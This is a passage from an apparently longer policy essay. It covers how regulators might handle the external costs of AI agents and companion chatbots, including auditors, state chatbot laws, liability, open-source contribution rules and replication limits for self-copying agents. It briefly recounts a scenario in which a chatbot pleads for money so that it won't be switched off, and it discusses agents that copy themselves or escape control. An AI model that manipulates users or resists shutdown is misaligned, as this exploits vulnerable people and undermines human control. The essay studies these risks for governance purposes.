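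Stress tests have a more basic gap for external costs, because they measure only what the firm itself would lose. A bank that lends to a coal-fired power station reports the loan it may not get back, but not the damage to a flooded house unless it also holds the mortgage. An agent company would likewise report refunds and lawsuits, but not the time volunteers spend reviewing its agents' code. The regulator would have to ask about external costs separately, for example by requiring the company to report how many changes its agents submit to other people's projects.

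### Dividing the work

Scenarios are best at proposing possible costs, who would bear them, and what sign to look for. Measurement can then establish whether a cost exists and how large it is, and forecasters can estimate how likely it is to grow. For example, after a scenario raises the possibility that engineers will lose practice, an employer can test for it by timing their repairs without agents. Forecasters can then estimate the chance that the average repair time without agents will have doubled by the end of 2028, which can be checked when the date arrives.

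The odds may depend on what governments and companies do in the meantime. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows for this by asking 272 experts about two fixed futures, one in which organisations carry on as usual and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The difference between the two sets of answers is an estimate of what those efforts would achieve.

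Some external costs, such as outages caused by agents that copy themselves, can't be measured until it is too late to prevent them. Decisions about these have to rest largely on estimates of how likely they are. Given what happened to Tetlock's experts, it would be wise to get those estimates from people who did not help write the scenario.

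## Rules that change the signal or move the cost

In the earlier example of two chatbots, B spread faster than A because it kept people talking late into the night, and average welfare fell. To prevent this, a government could have someone other than the companies decide what counts as success, forbid the tactics that raised B's score, make B's maker pay for the harm, or limit how many copies of B may run. Governments, courts and software projects are trying versions of the first three, but the fourth has mostly not been put into practice.

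| What changes | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the signal | Outside auditors at six AI companies | Promised by 31 December, voluntary |
| The signal | Limits on companion chatbots' tactics | Laws in twelve US states, three in force |
| The signal | Payments that steer the choice of agent | Calculated from recorded data only |
| Who pays | Liability and insurance | Some settlements, patchy cover |
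| Who pays | Open-source rules on AI submissions | In force in hundreds of projects |
| Copying | Replication thresholds, containment levels | Proposals |

Nobody seems to have measured yet whether any of the rules in force has made users or outsiders better off.

### Auditors hired by the audited

A laboratory that tests its own models has a stake in the result, so one remedy is to have an outsider check them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 and agreed on its deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors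 to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor with access to a company's records could find much that a leaderboard doesn't show, such as failures in everyday use. The promised controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That would prevent some external costs, such as an agent running up bills on a stranger's account, but it wouldn't obviously reduce maintainers' review time or keep a teenager from withdrawing from friends.

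The companies will also choose their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and others tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and re-checked some of their readings, the auditors passed far fewer factories that broke the limits, and the factories cut their emissions. Pollution is easier to measure than model safety, but the result suggests that who pays the auditor matters a lot.

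### Laws on companion chatbots

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists those of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force; the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and tactics that maximise engagement, such as awarding points for staying.

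These protections change what the signal rewards. A company may still select by engagement, but it may no longer raise a minor's engagement in certain ways. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Washington's law restricts chatbots from building romantic bonds with minors or seeking purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". In the Remora scenario, a chatbot asks a lonely man for money so that it won't be switched off. That request would break the rule if the user were 15, but not when the user is an adult.

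California has already replaced part of its first chatbot law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that SB 243, in force since January 2026, required a reminder to take a break every three hours when the operator knew that a user was a minor. A minor who talked for two hours every night would never see one. The new law, SB 1119, requires operators either to establish each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, operators that allow children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits and turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default.

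That default could weaken the bond itself, since a companion that remembers nothing is harder to get attached to. The law also limits how long minors may talk to a chatbot (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In the earlier A/B test example, ten users went from one hour a day to six. If those ten had been minors, a one-hour daily limit would have removed the whole apparent gain.

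Disclosure may do little, since the label did not change how much flattering advice influenced people in the earlier experiments. The rules on conduct may do better, but a company that keeps testing new versions for engagement will tend to find tactics the law doesn't cover, even if nobody is looking for a loophole. In the goodbye experiment, the reply that held users longest was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and lawyers could disagree about whether that is manipulation.

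Connecticut forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Unlike a list of required safeguards, this rule covers tactics nobody has thought of yet. But users can coax most language models into almost anything, so a cautious provider may turn minors away.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun to ask for figures that only companies hold. In September 2025 it ordered seven firms, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release (FTC, 2025). The study has no law-enforcement purpose, and after 15 months there is no sign of a published report. It asks about children and teenagers who use the products, but not about what families, schools and clinics spend on these users.

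A separate FTC investigation has more force and could lead to penalties, though the agency hasn't announced any. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes the demands as subpoenas.

### Paying people to choose a different agent

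A signal can also change because somebody attaches money to it. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's bargaining game, two players chose agents that left both worse off. The paper proposes a *mediator*, a platform or regulator that influences which agents people deploy before those agents meet. The mediator can ban an option, pay for one, recommend matching choices to both sides, or control what each side knows. Banning the price-lookup tool in the game leads to the highest total payoff, although Player 2 loses 0.05 while Player 1 gains 0.72.

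Sometimes the mediator only has to promise a payment. Suppose two companies each decide whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or in a fixed format. The first number in each cell is Company 1's payoff.

| | Company 2: language | Company 2: format |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Company 1: format** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The companies prefer different matches, and a mismatch hurts both. The mediator now promises 8 to a company that chooses language when the other chooses the format. If Company 1 chooses language, Company 2 earns 3 with language and −2 with the format. If Company 1 chooses the format, Company 2 earns 6 with language (−2 plus the promised 8) and 5 with the format. Language is better for Company 2 either way, and the same holds for Company 1. Both choose language, so they never mismatch and the mediator pays nothing.

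In the game that Madmon and Tennenholtz built from records of real language models, the vouchers cost about a third of what they added to the combined payoff. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised that payoff by about 11 per cent, but only if the mediator also removed one old Gemini model from the list. If that model stayed available, the game had a second stable outcome, in which the combined payoff was lower than with no rule.

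A mediator therefore has to know the payoffs well, and may not be neutral. A platform that sells Gemini models would favor a Gemini-only rule regardless of its effect on welfare. Madmon and Tennenholtz concede that a rule can hurt outsiders, such as the makers of a banned tool, and suggest counting them as players in the game, but someone would still have to measure their losses.

### Making the provider pay

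Liability can make sellers account for costs that their customers don't see. Suppose a coding agent's seller knows that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that would cost a bank's customers $10 million. A security check costing $30,000 a year would halve that chance. The check is worth $50,000 a year to the bank's customers, but nothing to a seller that doesn't have to compensate them. If a court would make the seller cover the loss, the seller is better off buying the check. But if the seller has only $2 million to lose, the check saves it only $10,000 a year, so it is better off without it.

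Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million would restore the incentive if the insurer can tell whether the seller runs the check and charges less when it does. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI cover will develop as cyber insurance did, with premiums tied to specific safety practices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on the measurements such premiums would need, linking the losses an insurer might have to cover with an agent's recorded behaviour and its customers' exposure.

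Insurance cover for AI risks is uneven for now. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 threat types with 26 insurance products and finds that insurers are sorting AI risks by type. Some cover models that perform badly or invent facts, while parts of the wider liability market are excluding AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a news report that Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb won approval to drop AI coverage. Insurers can pool many unrelated losses, but a single flaw copied into a thousand companies' software, as in the Lamarck scenario, would make all those companies claim at once.

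Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours strict but capped liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The cap would make such accidents easier to insure, but victims would bear any loss above it.

Some companion providers have already paid. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million data-protection fine on Replika within 14 months. It also notes that SB 243 lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. But what people sue over depends partly on which claims the law makes easy. Wiretap lawsuits over chatbots, which concern the data they collect, rose from two in 2021 to 30 in 2025, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). A school counsellor who spends hours on a withdrawn pupil has no comparable claim,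 and curl's maintainers couldn't realistically sue hundreds of strangers for an hour's reading each.

### Projects that send the work back

Maintainers can shift some of the checking back to contributors without going to court. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular projects sampled on GitHub. While 14.9 per cent forbid AI in code contributions, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage it. Two-thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the work, and 43 per cent make the contributor accountable for it.

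Many policies also include penalties or limits. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures. Nearly half were aggressive closures of pull requests, about a fifth were bans on users, and 14 per cent were rules against fully autonomous agents.

The invented project that lost five hours a month to AI submissions shows why conditions might work better than a ban. Suppose a rule that contributors must check their work before submitting it deters 40 of the 80 submissions, including three that the project would have merged. Each remaining submission still takes an hour to review, and each merge still saves two and a half hours after accounting for repairs.

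| Rule | Submissions | Merges | Net hours gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80 | 30 | −5 |
| No AI submissions | 20 | 12 | +10 |
| Contributors check first | 40 | 27 | +27.5 |

The result depends on whether contributors obey the rules, and maintainers can rarely tell whether they understood a change before sending it. Almost half of the policies require contributors to disclose their use of AI, but they differ on what to disclose and where. Strict limits on newcomers would also turn away the beginners whom projects hope to train. Maintainers are still adjusting their policies, and had revised 51 per cent of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues followed. The researchers catalogued the rules but did not test whether they save anyone time.

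### When a replication rate below one is not enough

Ulrich proposes four instruments for steering software that evolves: limits on how fast it replicates, a public registry of flaws in self-modifying code, digital biosafety levels, and adaptive regulatory sandboxes.

The first rule is based on a number from epidemiology, *R*₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If *R*₀ is below one, each generation of cases is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. A regulator might require that each unwanted copy of an agent leave fewer than one successor on average.

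That would work if the unwanted copies had no other source. But suppose each one leaves 0.5 successors on average and then stops, while a permitted population of 1,000 agents doubles every round. Each round, 1 per cent of the permitted agents also become unwanted copies, perhaps because customers lose track of them.

| Round | Permitted agents | Newly shed | Successors of earlier unwanted copies | Total unwanted |
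|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 40 | 12.5 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 80 | 26.25 | 106.25 |

The unwanted copies pass the test in every round, yet their number keeps rising. Their share settles at about 1.3 per cent of the permitted population, and their number then doubles whenever that population does. Stopping the unwanted copies from reproducing at all would lower their share only to 1 per cent, while cutting the leak from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would remove nine-tenths of them. If the permitted population stayed at 1,000, the number of unwanted copies would level off at 20.

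Diseases that people catch from animals can follow this pattern. Middle East respiratory syndrome generally spreads too poorly between people to sustain an epidemic, but it keeps coming back because camels carry it. A threshold for software would therefore need an accompanying rule for the legitimate product, such as a limit on how many copies its owner may lose track of.

An average can also hide a variant that is spreading. Suppose 90 unwanted copies leave 0.7 successors each and ten leave 1.5 each. The average is 0.78, so the total falls at first, from 100 to 78, 67 and then 65. In the fourth round it rises to 72, because the faster-spreading variant has taken over. A regulator who watched only the total would see improvement for the first three rounds.

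### Registries, containment and release conditions

Software companies already report flaws to public catalogues. Code that modifies itself is harder to list, because the flawed version may have changed by the time anyone reads the entry, and attackers can use the entry to look for versions descended from the flawed one. The registry would be more useful if combined with the lineage records that Rana and Singh want developers to keep. If those records showed which later versions had inherited the faulty part, whoever runs the registry could warn the users of those versions too.

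Biosafety levels sort laboratories by how dangerous their microbes are, with stricter containment at each step. A digital version might let harmless programs run anywhere but allow self-replicating ones only on isolated machines. Containment sometimes fails, as when SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, after the original outbreak was over. Hobbyists can also keep a downloaded model at home, unlike the most dangerous microbes, and changing the model's level later won't remove their copies.

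A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision. If the sandbox is adaptive, the regulator changes the rules as results come in, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But a trial can miss harms that appear only at scale, like those caused by the restaurant agents that double-book.

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. They would check for five properties:

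- The system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market success or escape from control determine which versions persist.
- The system can act on its surroundings through a browser, a cloud account, a robot or an office workflow.

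Cursor's Composer appears to have all of these properties except the first, since Cursor makes the copies. Spore.fun's agents had all five. The checklist separates these two cases sensibly, but many ordinary products would also have four of the properties, and the checklist sets no threshold for any of them.

The release conditions are more definite. They include revocable variants, shutdown tests, a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves, operation in an isolated environment and an independent log of risky actions. A regulator could check most of these without deciding whether AI evolves in Hendrycks's sense. But Rana and Singh's letter contains no data, and nobody has tried the scheme on a real release.

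Limits on copying are also hardest to apply in the settings that most worry Müller and colleagues. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by who can apply controls. A company can control every agent on its own systems. On a shared platform, it depends on rules that all participants accept. On the open internet, nobody has overall authority, and the necessary controls come largely from public infrastructure and collective action.

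### An economy with a fence

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a sandbox economy, a market that keeps agents' dealings with one another partly separate from everyone else's. The sandbox's *permeability* is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. Agents might trade in their own currency, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash like the one automated trading helped cause in 2010 would be less likely to spread.

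A bounded market could also change what agents compete on. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives credit to spend on a later request. In the case of the Friday-evening restaurants, an agent that kept a spare booking would forgo the credit it could have earned by releasing the table. The restaurant would benefit, but a diner who books by phone would still be outside the system.

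A completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. Every company also gains by connecting its own agents more closely to real money. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that no single actor can set how permeable the market is, because that results from everyone's choices. They add that a more capable assistant negotiates better deals for its user, which could widen existing inequalities within the market. They offer arguments and examples, but no trial of a whole economy of this kind.

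### Who chooses the regulator's measure

Regulators also rely on measures, and companies can learn to meet them without achieving their purpose. English hospitals did this by putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Several of the chatbot bills would require companies to report to the state how often they refer users to mental health services. Suppose two chatbots each talk to 100 people in crisis, and one recognises the crisis in 90 of them while the other recognises it in 30. The second would report a third as many referrals and look safer. If the regulator instead rewarded high numbers, companies could refer anyone who mentioned a bad day.

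Companies often help write the rules they will face. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes six similar bills from early 2026, five of which exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excused products from Google and Meta. The most restrictive bills let only the state's attorney general enforce the law. Google supported three of the six. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write rules that exempt some of their key products.

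Industry groups have a reasonable argument about privacy. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that companies can't verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy. Adam's Law, proposed in California, would allow this intrusion where an app store can't pass on a user's age, by letting operators estimate it from a face or check an identity document. Adults would have to go through this too, unless the operator gave everyone the children's version.

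Lobbying doesn't always succeed. Hawaii's bill was one of the six, but the exemption may not have made it into the law. Tobey and colleagues describe that law as the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business or other narrow uses.

Open-source maintainers are unusual because they both bear the cost and write the rules. Most of them chose to allow AI under conditions. A public regulator could do the same by giving seats to maintainers, parents or website owners when it decides what companies must report, though these groups would also push for figures that favour them.

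### Rules that help the largest companies

Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small providers most. If audits, age checks and risk assessments cost $500,000 a year, a company with 50 million users pays one cent per user, while a company with 50,000 pays $10. *Operational Agency* acknowledges this problem for small firms and open-source projects and proposes targeted help. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that bills in 34 states define chatbots in widely different ways, so a provider may need a different version for each state.

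OpenAI supports Adam's Law, perhaps because the law is good, because OpenAI can afford the audits more easily than its rivals, or both. Uneven compliance costs raise a question of fairness, and they can also affect which products survive. In the goodbye audit, Flourish was the only companion app that never tried to keep users from leaving. If these costs forced a small provider like Flourish to close while PolyBuzz could pay them, the law would help the worse product spread.

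Lawmakers can exempt small providers where harm grows with the provider's size. An exemption would work poorly for a small population of self-copying agents with a large leak, or for companion apps, because a small app can do as much damage to one teenager as a large one.

Rules can also remove benefits that regulators don't count. Under Adam's Law, an operator that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of the new duties, so exclusion may be the cheapest way to comply. Both a teenager who had stopped seeing friends and one who used a chatbot to practise a difficult conversation would then lose access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly objected that California's separate law on addictive social media would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The curl software project would also have missed real flaws if it had refused every AI-assisted report.
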